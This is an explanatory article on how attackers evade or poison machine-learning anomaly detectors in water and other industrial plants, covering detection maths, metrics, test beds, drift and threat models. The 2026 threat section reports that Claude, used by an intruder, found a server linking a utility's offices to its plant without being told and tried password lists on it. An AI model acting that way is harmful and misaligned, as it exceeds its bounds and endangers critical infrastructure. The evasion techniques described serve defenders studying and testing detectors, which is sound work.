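# Adversarial attacks on machine learning anomaly detectors in critical infrastructure

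## How anomaly detectors watch industrial plants

Power grids, water works and chemical plants rely on industrial control systems, which consist of the sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that run a physical process. These systems continuously report sensor readings and actuator states, known as process data. An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal process data looks like and raises an alarm when new data departs from it. Many recent detectors are neural networks, and researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can mislead learned models, have been looking for ways to fool them.

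Detecting anomalies in an industrial plant is difficult for any kind of model. Pumps wear out, demand changes with the seasons and technicians recalibrate sensors, so the detector has to tolerate slow change while still catching attacks that almost never happen. An attacker can hide within that tolerance or exploit it to corrupt what the detector learns.

### From the tank to the detector

A level sensor in a water tank might measure 60 centimetres and send that reading to an on-site controller. This is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with set limits, and switches the pumps and valves, which are called actuators. If the water level falls too far, the controller starts the filling pump.

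The controller then reports the level and the pump's state to the supervisory computer, which sits in a separate part of the network. Engineers also program the controllers from this computer. It sends the level to an operator's screen and to the historian, a server that archives everything the controllers report. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), the detector is in the same part of the network as the supervisory computer. In the layout studied in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020), the supervisory computer sends data directly to the detector.

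The detector receives the tank's level only as a number that has passed through several devices. Erba and colleagues note that plants still have to accommodate field devices that are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. A false low level sent from the sensor reaches both the controller and the control room, and the controller may keep filling a full tank until it overflows, whereas a false level inserted between the controller and the supervisory computer reaches only the control room.

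Attackers do tamper with this data. In July 2026 US agencies expanded a warning about a campaign in which intruders altered what operators saw on their screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Intruders are also collecting information that would help them tamper with the data effectively. The industrial security company Dragos found that several groups now map control loops and copy alarm data from the plants they enter, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

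Many attacks are cruder and can be noticed without machine learning. Days after that warning, water utilities in at least seven states reported to the FBI that intruders had changed the addresses and passwords of controllers reachable from the internet, and that they had lost monitoring and control. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped, and workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control. An anomaly detector is useful when the data keeps arriving and every number in it looks plausible.

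### Why the training data is normal data

A working plant continuously produces normal process data but has almost no examples of attacks on itself. Recorded attacks happened to other equipment, and a model trained to recognise them might miss a new kind of attack. Engineers therefore train the detector on a long period of normal operation and treat data that does not fit that pattern as suspect.

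In this way, the detector mostly learns how the signals move together. A level of 60 centimetres is normal on its own and would not trigger a fixed high-level or low-level alarm, but it is abnormal if the outlet pump has been running for an hour and the level has not moved. Erba and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, meaning an observation that is abnormal only when considered alongside the other variables.

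An anomaly detector that learns normal behavior from past data raises alarms for harmless changes, such as a new pump or a dry summer, because they don't fit that data. Lasting changes in what is normal are called drift. The method also assumes that the training data was normal. If an intruder was already falsifying readings when the data was collected, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

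### From a reading to an alarm

Detection takes four steps, and Kravchik and colleagues give the exact form of each for the most common design.

Detectors first estimate what the readings should have been. Some predict the next reading from earlier ones. Others reconstruct the current readings, typically with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The narrow layer cannot store every value, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as the level falling while the outlet pump runs. Training minimizes the total squared difference between the real and rebuilt data over the record of normal operation. The differences should then be larger for data that breaks these regularities.

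The second step is the residual, the gap between a reading and the value the detector expected. A plant has many signals, so the detector needs one number for all of them. Kravchik and colleagues take the largest gap. If x is the real value of signal i at time t and x̂ is the expected one, then

r(t) = max over i of |x(t, i) − x̂(t, i)|

Erba and colleagues target detectors that average the squared gaps between expected and measured values, rather than using the largest gap. Averaging makes a large change to one signal less visible. If a plant has 82 signals, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, with an ordinary error of 0.05 on each, and an attacker pushes one signal 0.5 away from its expected value, the largest gap rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. The average squared gap only slightly more than doubles, from 0.0025 to about 0.0055. However, a single faulty instrument can set off the alarm in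 a detector that uses the largest gap.

Third, the detector compares the residual with a threshold, written τ. Fourth, to keep a passing glitch from raising an alarm, it requires the residual to stay above the threshold for a full detection window of K consecutive readings. That is the same as asking whether the smallest residual in the window exceeds the threshold:

alarm at time t if min(r(t−K+1), …, r(t)) > τ

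This calculation for the water tank uses invented numbers. The outlet pump is running, so the level should fall by 1 centimetre per reading. The threshold is 3 centimetres and the detection window is three readings. A splash makes reading 1 inaccurate. From reading 3 on, an attacker reports a steady 62 centimetres while the tank drains.

| Reading | Reported level (cm) | Expected level (cm) | Residual (cm) | Smallest residual in the last three | Alarm |
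|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 60 | 4 | – | no |
| 2 | 60 | 59 | 1 | – | no |
| 3 | 62 | 58 | 4 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 62 | 57 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 62 | 56 | 6 | 4 | yes |

The window kept the splash from setting off a false alarm at reading 1, but it delayed the alarm for the attack from reading 3 to reading 5. How much a delay matters depends on how often the plant logs readings. Kravchik and colleagues give ten samples as a typical window, which is ten seconds in a plant that logs every second and ten hours in one that logs every hour.

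In this example, the detector would not have raised an alarm at any point in the attack if the attacker had kept the reported level within 3 centimetres of the expected one. Evasion means altering the data a trained detector sees so that an attack looks normal. Poisoning means altering the data a detector learns from so that it later accepts an attack as normal. Poisoning is possible because operators often retrain their detectors on new process data to keep up with drift.

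### Four ways to count the results

Four counts show how well a detector works. In a hypothetical test of 1,100 readings, 100 come from attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal readings | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attack readings that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, here 80 of 120, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that the detector flags, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Although the false-alarm rate is only 4%, one flag in three in this table is false because normal readings outnumber attack readings ten to one. Precision would be lower in a real plant, where attack readings are far rarer.

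F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the table is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't score well by doing well on only one. A detector that flagged every reading would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 9%. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.17. Accuracy would not help, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still be correct on 91% of the readings.

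All of these measures count individual readings, but operators care whether the detector catches an attack. The tank detector above caught its attack, yet its recall is only 33% because it flagged one of the three attack readings.

### The four standard test beds

Utilities seldom publish their process data, least of all data from a real attack. Researchers mostly work with four public substitutes.

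| Test bed | What it is | Signals | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) | A small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design | 51 sensors and actuators, logged every second | 11 days: 7 normal, 4 with 36 attacks |
| WADI (Water Distribution) | A small working distribution network at the same university | More than 120 sensors and actuators, logged every second | 16 days: 14 normal, 2 with 15 attacks |
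| BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) | Data for a research competition, from a simulated town water network | 43, logged every hour | A normal year, then about nine months with 14 attacks |
| Tennessee Eastman | A simulation of a chemical process, which two engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993 | 41 measurements and 12 control settings | None fixed: researchers run it as long as they like and add their own attacks |

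Signal counts vary slightly between papers because researchers drop some columns. Erba and colleagues, for instance, use 82 sensors from WADI.

SWaT and WADI recorded real water running through real pumps, but their week or two of normal operation includes no change of season, so doing well on them doesn't show that a detector can handle one. BATADAL covers a full year, but its data are simulated and hourly. The attacks are also unrealistically frequent, making up about one in eight readings during SWaT's four attack days.

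None of the four covers a power grid, and only Tennessee Eastman is a running simulation. SWaT, WADI and BATADAL are recordings, so a researcher can falsify a reading, but the rest of the record stays the same and the controller never responds. In a running simulation, the controller acts on the false reading, which changes the process and the other signals. Those changes may expose the attacker or spoil the attack. Kravchik and colleagues suspected that this response has a major effect on whether poisoning works, so they ran one of their attacks on the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

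### The threat in 2026

Attacks with physical effects remain few. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, counted 57 publicly recorded cases in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The 57 include ransomware attacks that stopped production but hit only office computers; 14 were the work of states or activists, who generally want to cause physical damage. Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, read the same data as largely unchanged since 2022. The count predates July 2026, when attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems and disrupted some of them, according to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, as cited in eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. Intruders have clearly begun to use AI. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving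 Monterrey, Mexico, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the plant, without being told to look for it, and then tried long lists of passwords on it. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory, describes attackers using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against plant controllers, probably to prepare for disruption. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack agents, some of them at critical infrastructure operators. In its view, reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against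 Federal Agencies*, the agents add speed and scale but use the same techniques as before. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, but, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, it did not identify who was behind them.

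## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare and the plant changes

Nearly every reading a deployed detector receives is normal, so a false-alarm rate that looks small on a test bed can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

Take a detector that makes one decision a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the detector flags 864 of them, a little over 14 minutes, on a day when nothing is wrong. Now assume that the plant comes under attack for one hour a year, and that the detector flags 68% of the attack readings. Erba and colleagues measured that recall on WADI before they began falsifying readings. Precision then depends on the recall R, the false-alarm rate f and the share p of all readings that come from attacks:

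precision = R·p / (R·p + f·(1 − p))

The same detector looks very different on benchmark data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors on a pool of 449,919 SWaT readings, about 12% of them from attacks.

| | Plant, one year | SWaT pool |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 31,536,000 | 449,919 |
| Attack readings | 3,600 (0.011%) | 54,621 (12.14%) |
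| Attack readings flagged, at 68% recall | 2,448 | 37,142 |
| Normal readings flagged, at a 1% false-alarm rate | 315,324 | 3,953 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 90% |

The two columns have the same recall and false-alarm rate, but the share of attacks differs, which lowers precision from nine flagged readings in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are. For half the flagged seconds at the plant to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or roughly seven seconds of false alarms a day.

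An operator who gets 14 minutes of false alarms a day will reasonably ask for a less sensitive detector, while the security team reasonably wants to catch the one attack of the year. The same threshold controls both false alarms and missed attacks, so raising it to reduce false alarms also makes the attack easier to miss.

### How drift breaks a calibrated threshold

To get a 1% false-alarm rate, engineers usually run the detector on normal data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores, the value that only 1% of them exceed. The rate stays at 1% as long as the plant behaves as it did when the data was recorded.

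A threshold set on normal data may not keep its intended false alarm rate for long. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, calibrated five published detectors this way on normal SWaT data, then counted alarms on later readings labelled normal. Four of the five flagged between 78% and 80% of those readings, which would give an operator about 19 hours of false alarms a day instead of 14 minutes. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a process model from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. This gap on the same plant suggests that the choice of detector matters as much as the amount of drift. The study does not identify a physical cause for the alarms, and some of the readings labelled normal were taken while the plant was still recovering from an earlier attack.

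Individual sensors show part of the cause. According to *DAICS* (2020), one water conductivity sensor in the SWaT dataset stays between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data but ranges from 168 to 267 in the test data. A range check that accepted both recordings would need a band of 104 units instead of 21, and any false reading inside that band would pass. Backup equipment, such as a spare pump, can also change what normal operation looks like.

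Detection was worse on data collected from the same test bed years later. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, built a neural network that predicts the next state of SWaT from recent readings. They had already dropped many of the chemical sensors because those drifted too much, and kept flows, water levels, pumps and valves. The detector reached an F1 of 0.82 on the original test data. On data recorded at SWaT in July 2019, it flagged virtually everything, even after the new signals were rescaled to match the old ones. Retraining on the first two hours of the new recording brought F1 back to only 0.63, or 0.52 with thresholds chosen without any attack data, as an operator would have to choose them. Drift explains why the original detector flagged virtually everything, but it doesn't explain the whole drop in F1, because the new recording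 was short and one long, easy attack had raised the original score.

### Wireless links add a second kind of change

Some detectors monitor network traffic instead of process data. In a wired plant, controllers and sensors exchange messages on a steady cycle, so a detector can learn the usual gap between packets and raise an alarm when it changes. Attacks that insert, delay or drop messages tend to change this gap.

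Radio links also disturb it. *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bottle-filling plant three times, changing only how its devices communicated, and staged the same 20 attacks each time.

| Communication | Attacks detected, of 20 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wired | 19 | 0 |
| 5G, good signal | 19 | 4 |
| 5G, degraded signal | 15 | 17 |

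Each row shows a detector trained under the conditions in which it ran. Most of the 17 false alerts came near the end of the run, where they made the last four genuine alerts impossible to pick out.

*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean gap between packets on one link barely changed, from 46.06 milliseconds when wired to 45.97 on a disturbed wireless channel, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector with bounds tight enough to be useful on the wired link will treat much of that variation as an attack.

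Training on the noisy channel doesn't solve the problem, because the detector learns wider bounds. When Lenz and colleagues moved the detector trained on degraded 5G to the good channel, it caught 15 attacks, while the detector trained on the good channel caught 19. The reverse move was worse, because the detector trained on the good channel alerted constantly on the degraded one and couldn't distinguish attacks from quiet periods. Signal quality can change within minutes, so a plant could experience both conditions in one shift.

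An outsider may be able to cause the change. In the same simulation, a transmitter outside the building raised timing variation on the plant's radio link without access to its network. The experiment did not measure how the detectors responded to jamming, but an attacker able to set off false alarms at will could wear down the operators' attention before doing anything else. Lenz and colleagues left out detectors that read only process values because they do not use packet timing.

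### What the usual remedies leave unreported

Operators have four common ways to quiet a noisy detector. Each reduces the number of alarms, which is easy to measure, but the attacks missed as a result do not appear in the alarm log.

Raising the threshold is the simplest response. It stops the alarms caused by modest drift, but it also hides every attack that keeps the residual below the new value. How much harm that allows depends on where the detector gets its expected value. In the water-tank example earlier, the detector calculated the expected level independently of the reported one, so a threshold of 3 centimetres limited the error in a false reading to 3 centimetres. Many detectors instead predict the next reading from the last ones reported. Each false reading then shifts the next prediction, and the attacker can add up to 3 centimetres of error every time.

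A longer detection window works well against false alarms from random noise. If each normal reading had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, three in a row would do so one time in a million, or about once every 12 days at one reading a second. But readings from a real plant are not independent. A sensor that reads 5 centimetres too high after recalibration exceeds a 3-centimetre threshold every time, so a longer window will not stop the false alarms. It will also cause the detector to miss any attack that ends before the window fills, and any longer attack whose residual drops below the threshold at least once in every window.

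Smoothing replaces each residual with an average over recent readings, which shrinks short spikes, including those an attacker causes. With an average over ten readings, a single reading that is 20 centimetres wrong raises the smoothed residual by 2 centimetres, which is under the threshold. The average also rises slowly at the start of a sustained attack, which delays the alarm.

The fourth remedy, an adaptive threshold or reference, updates the definition of normal using recent data, and is the only one of the four aimed directly at drift. Shi and colleagues tested it by keeping each detector fixed and refitting the statistics that describe its normal residuals. They refitted these every hour on 12 hours of recent data, pausing when alarm activity was high. They measured the effect by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal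 one, where 0.5 is chance level.

Across fifteen combinations of detector and data set, never updating gave a mean AUC of 0.751 and always updating gave 0.759, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. On WADI, updating raised the GDN detector's AUC from 0.45 to about 0.79. On SWaT, it lowered the AUC of GeCo, the detector whose calibration had survived, from 0.89 to about 0.52. A long attack can enter the reference and be treated as normal. SWaT contains one attack of almost ten hours, which could fill most of a 12-hour reference.

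Updating only where residuals had stayed high for most of the recording raised the mean to 0.809. An operator could not copy that policy directly, because the check needs the complete recording and because a sustained attack can also keep residuals high. In a further trial on short batch processes, updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings the check selected. Another common safeguard, excluding flagged readings from the update, does not protect against an attack that stays below the threshold. Retraining the detector itself on recent data carries a similar risk.

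### Measuring how much room an attacker has

Recall cannot be used to measure how much these remedies weaken detection. It is the fraction of a fixed set of attacks that a detector catches, while a capable attacker adjusts the attack to the threshold. If the attacker always stays just below the threshold, recall is zero for every detector and setting, so it is no basis for choosing between them.

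Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a different question: how far can an attacker push the plant without causing an alarm? They assume an attacker who has compromised a sensor or an actuator and knows the detector's model, its test and its threshold. Their graph has two axes. The vertical axis is the largest deviation in a physical quantity that such an attacker can cause per unit of time while staying undetected. The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms, which is the length of an attack-free run divided by the number of alarms in it:

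expected time between false alarms = running time / number of false alarms

They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because the person answering the alarms can understand "one false alarm every three hours". Interpreting a rate of 0.1% requires knowing how often the detector makes a decision and how rare attacks are. The time between false alarms also allows a fair comparison between tests that decide at every reading and tests that wait for more evidence.

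A good detector sits low and to the right on this graph, which means it leaves an attacker little room and goes for long periods without alarms. Each threshold gives one point, and trying many thresholds traces a curve. The steps for choosing a threshold with this method are as follows.

1. Choose the quantity whose excursion would do damage, and find the margin between its normal limit and the point of damage.
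2. Run the detector on attack-free data and calculate the time between false alarms for each candidate threshold.
3. For the same thresholds, calculate the largest deviation that an undetected attacker could cause over a stated length of time.
4. Discard every threshold that allows a deviation larger than the margin, and choose the remaining one with the longest time between false alarms.
5. If that threshold still produces more alarms than the operators can check, improve the model or the test, because no setting of this detector meets both needs.

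Measuring false alarms and testing attacks require different data. Urbina and colleagues rate records from a working plant as the best source for false alarms, but nobody can safely attack a working plant. Simulation works well for testing attacks, but its false alarms are unrepresentative. A physical test bed falls between the two because some attacks would damage its equipment.

### What the method found

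Most of the published detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed were stateless, meaning that they compare each residual with the threshold and then forget it. The alternative is a stateful test, which remembers. The one they used, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total S of the residuals r:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ), with an alarm when S > τ

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the ordinary residual, so the total stays near zero in normal operation. Small deviations that persist add up until the total crosses the threshold.

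Suppose the water tank's detector predicts each level from the last reported one. With a stateless threshold of 3 centimetres (all numbers here are invented), an attacker can add 3 centimetres per reading without raising an alarm, or 30 centimetres in ten readings. With a CUSUM threshold of 3 centimetres and an allowance of 0.5, the attacker can add 3.5 centimetres once and then only 0.5 per reading, or 8 centimetres in ten readings. A fair comparison would set both tests to the same time between false alarms, as the graph does.

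On a real tank in the SWaT test bed, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The stateful test prevented an overflow at a setting that gave 170 minutes between false alarms, which they considered tolerable.

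That is about eight false alarms a day for one tank. A hundred detectors set the same way would produce around 850 a day, and the US water facility whose traffic the same researchers recorded had more than 100 controllers. The estimate also rests on an attack-free run of eight hours, which at that rate contains about three false alarms and is too short to include a change of season or, probably, a recalibration. A plant that uses the method should therefore measure the time between false alarms over the longest and most varied record it has, and again after any lasting change.

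Tests on other processes gave similar results. At the US facility, where the researchers could replay recorded traffic but not carry out attacks, the stateful test again allowed smaller undetected changes for the same time between false alarms. Predicting a signal using another signal that normally moves with it had the same effect, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

A better physical model also limits what an attacker can do undetected, at least for a while. In SWaT, the water's pH responds to dosing with a delay and in a way that a linear model describes poorly. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filtration membranes. With the linear model, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 within a four-minute attack. With the most detailed non-linear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker would succeed against any of the models,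 so the threshold only delays the attacker by minutes, and its value depends on whether someone takes an independent measurement in that time.

Tests without an adaptive attacker can miss a detector's weaknesses. Urbina and colleagues first tested a simple linear model on the same process, and the stateful test caught every attack they launched. The linear model's weakness appeared only when they let the attacker adapt.

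### When the plant absorbs the deviation

Engineers who run plants fairly object that control systems are designed to correct small errors, and safety systems to stop large ones. If the detector limits an attacker to small deviations, the rest of the plant may be able to correct them.

There is good evidence that the choice of controller can limit the damage from undetected attacks on actuators. Urbina and colleagues simulated the control that holds a power grid's frequency at 60 hertz and let an attacker tamper with the control signal. With a proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely. A proportional-integral controller, which also adds up past errors, brought the frequency back to 60, and the attacker eventually had to stop tampering to stay undetected. Actuator attacks are also harder to hide because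 the attacker must predict how the plant will respond, which on a grid requires predicting how much electricity customers will use.

Kravchik and colleagues met a related obstacle in their Tennessee Eastman test, where the control loops' response made both the process and the detector harder to manipulate.

Even in the grid simulation, the protection applied only to the final state, because the frequency still moved before the controller recovered it. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can cause irreparable damage to generators. The better controller also cannot be used on every generator, since several of these controllers working in parallel can make the grid unstable.

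When an attacker falsifies a sensor reading, the controller's correction pushes the real value off target. The controller brings the *reported* value to its target, so if the reported level is 10 centimetres too low, the real level settles 10 centimetres too high. Urbina and colleagues found the same long-term effect from sensor attacks under both types of controller. The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker can reach the actuators but not the measurements, and when a brief deviation does no harm.

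A safety system can cover the remaining cases if it has its own sensor, acts before damage occurs, and is out of the attacker's reach. The last condition can't be assumed, because the intruders that US agencies warned about in July 2026 disabled shutdown logic. Slow harm, such as a small dosing error that lowers product quality for weeks, may also never reach a trip limit.

An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly the values the detector expects while driving the plant into a different state. The residual stays at zero, so no threshold will catch the attack.

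## Deciding what attacker to test against

Many detectors catch an attacker who makes no attempt to hide, but none can catch one who controls every signal. Published robustness results fall somewhere between these extremes and mean little without a description of the attacker. Before testing, a tester should write down the attacker's goal, where the attacker alters the data, which sensors they can reach, what they know, and whether they can see the detector's output.

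In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) drew up a similar list for detectors that monitor ordinary computer networks. They found that many published attacks assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector or can try as often as they like without being noticed. A defender who prepares for that attacker may spend money on the wrong problem. The choices here concern evasion, which Ozbek and colleagues describe as the subject of most earlier industrial work. Poisoning needs a separate description of the attacker, who must be able to influence the training data.

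### What the attacker wants

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial detectors, models an attacker who can aim to hide an attack already under way on the plant or to cause alert fatigue, in which operators ignore alarms because too many are false.

The two goals need different tests. To test whether an attacker can hide an attack, the tester falsifies readings taken during one and counts how many the detector still flags. To test for alert fatigue, the tester falsifies readings taken during normal operation and counts the false alarms. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other, since the falsified data that Ghosh and colleagues produced rarely achieved both goals.

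If the attacker is trying to hide an attack, the threat statement should also name the physical harm, because a false reading that no longer makes the tank overflow gains the attacker nothing. Many studies use the attacks that come with a public data set. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, instead derived nine disturbances from an analysis of how the controls of a real sodium test loop could become unsafe. In one, the readings of several temperature sensors move together so that the pattern stays plausible. Another consists of small, infrequent setting changes that each look like an operator's.

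### Where the false data enters

In the water tank, a false low level reading that reaches the controller also reaches the detector. An attacker who wants an overflow therefore needs a value that is low enough to keep the pump running but still looks normal given the flow meter reading and the pump state.

An attacker between the controller and the supervisory computer can evade the detector more easily, because the false level doesn't affect the plant and only has to look normal. But the controller still receives the true level and stops the pump when it should, so the attacker must cause the overflow some other way, such as by taking over the controller. Some BATADAL attacks combine the two positions by sending a controller a false low level while sending the supervisory computer old, normal readings, which is called replay.

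Two groups reached opposite conclusions about similar detectors largely because they placed the attacker at different points in the system. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector but can alter only readings that both the controller and the detector receive. When the detector modeled a single water level, they found false readings that it accepted and that would still have drained the tank. When they added one more signal to the model, searching for readings the detector would accept removed the attack's physical effect. They concluded that such detectors resist evasion.

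In 2020 Erba and colleagues tested an attacker positioned between the controllers and the supervisory computer, who could hide most attack readings by altering a few sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai had already objected to an earlier version of that work, arguing that an attacker who can send different readings to the controller and the detector is unrealistically strong. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes excluding this ability as weakening the attacker to demonstrate robustness.

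The right attacker to test against depends on how the plant is wired. Kravchik and Shabtai assume sensors spread over a wide area that report to a controller in a guarded building, so the exposed link is between the sensors and the controller. In a water network with remote pumping stations, each with its own controller, the exposed link may be between the controllers and the control room. A utility can easily have both arrangements.

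The attacker's position also determines what equipment the test needs. Ghosh and colleagues put their attacker between the sensors and the controllers, but they test on recordings, in which the controller never reacts to the attack. Blakely has the same problem when simulating disturbances to actuators, and could not tell whether it made them easier or harder to detect. The missing reaction removes a clue the detector could use, but it also leaves the original deviation uncorrected and therefore larger. If the threat statement puts the attacker between the sensors and the controller, the tester needs a running simulation or a test bed.

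*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who changes only when observations arrive, not their values. Testing a detector on falsified readings does not show how it would handle this attacker. In some other studies, the attacker alters the numbers inside the detector after it has processed the incoming data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since an attacker with that much control has simpler ways to get past the detector.

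### Which sensors, and what the attacker knows

Erba and colleagues (2020) distinguish three degrees of access. The first attacker can read and alter every signal, perhaps after breaking into the supervisory computer. The second can read every signal but alter only those from one substation. The third, the most limited, can read and alter only that substation's signals.

The number of sensors an attacker must alter doesn't show how hard it is to gain control of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo et al., 2019) reports that attacks on SWaT required altering 2.87 of 12 sensors on average. A utility can't judge what that figure means for its own plant without knowing whether the equivalent sensors there share a controller. Erba and colleagues tested both the sensors that suited the attacker best and the sensors wired to a single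 controller. The first selection shows the worst case for the defender, and the second is closer to what an intruder is likely to control. The attacker's access also limits which methods work. On BATADAL, replaying old readings raised more alarms than it removed unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the signals, because the replayed readings disagreed with the true ones beside them.

The next choice is how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the detector's model and settings, and a black-box attacker does not, but papers differ on what else a black-box attacker knows. In Erba and colleagues' 2020 study, the black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, has listened to normal readings, and never learns whether an alarm went off. In *FEVA-ICS*, the black-box attacker doesn't know the type of model but does see the alarms, which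 is a large advantage. A threat statement that gives only the label "black-box" omits the most important detail, which is whether the attacker sees the alarms.

Attackers also differ in how well they know the plant. Zizzo and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot predict the plant's behavior can only make each reading look as normal as possible when it arrives, while one who can predict it can plan the whole deception in advance. Their attacker can forecast the plant almost perfectly, missing only the random noise in each sensor.

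Blakely ranks attackers by this kind of knowledge alone:

- The attacker knows the range each signal normally covers, and stays where the plant usually operates.
- The attacker also knows the physics and how signals move together, and goes beyond usual operation but stays within the limits.
- The attacker knows the physics and is willing to sit at the limits.
- The attacker knows nothing and goes past them.

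Blakely mostly reports results for the second level, where attacks don't trigger a simple limit alarm and catching them depends on the detector. Blakely acknowledges that the match between knowledge and severity is an assumption. None of the four attackers adapts to the detector, and Blakely warns that one who did would be stronger than any in the study. Even without adapting, replay attacks got past every family of detectors, on both the real facility and a simulated chemical plant.

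### Whether the attacker can query the detector

An attacker who can repeatedly query a detector, meaning send it data and see whether it raises an alarm, can adjust false readings until the alarm stays silent. Erba and colleagues rule this out in their 2020 study because each failed attempt might alert the operators. Ghosh and colleagues allow it, and their attacker learns whether an alert occurred either by probing or by quietly watching.

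The objection holds for an attacker who probes the live detector and wants to stay hidden. It is much weaker for an attacker who wants to cause alert fatigue, since false alarms serve that goal, and it does not apply to one who probes a private copy of the detector.

Apruzzese and colleagues, writing about network detectors, name three situations in which an attacker could get answers:

- The detector automatically blocks what it flags, so the attacker can see what gets through.
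- The attacker can read the detector's log or console.
- The attacker buys the same commercial product and experiments on it.

They think each is difficult. In a plant, the console may be the easiest of the three, because designs often put the detector in the same part of the network as the supervisory computer, where an intruder may be able to read the alarm list. Buying the product helps less, since the attacker would still have to train it on the plant's own data. Someone who has recorded that data for a few weeks could train a close copy of the plant's detector.

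The main attack in *FEVA-ICS* seems to need a copy of the detector that the attacker can query. It tries several changes to a stretch of readings, such as two minutes of data, and keeps the change that fools the detector most. The number of queries grows with the number of sensors the attacker can alter. With 25 sensors and one query for each, the attacker needs 25 outputs for the same two minutes, but a live detector evaluates those two minutes only once. Ghosh and colleagues also test attacks developed on a substitute model, but they choose the substitute by comparing its outputs with the real detector's. They list attacks that need neither queries nor a substitute as future work.

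A sensible order is to test first against an attacker who cannot query the detector, then against one who can. If the detector withstands the second, harsher test, the plant has some reason to trust it. If it fails, the plant can check who can read the alarm list and who has copies of the training data.

### Which published attacks would work on a real network

Most evasion studies alter a recorded data set, so the attacker can see and change everything at once, with no delay. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues examined whether an intruder on a real network could carry out nine published approaches, and found serious obstacles for five.

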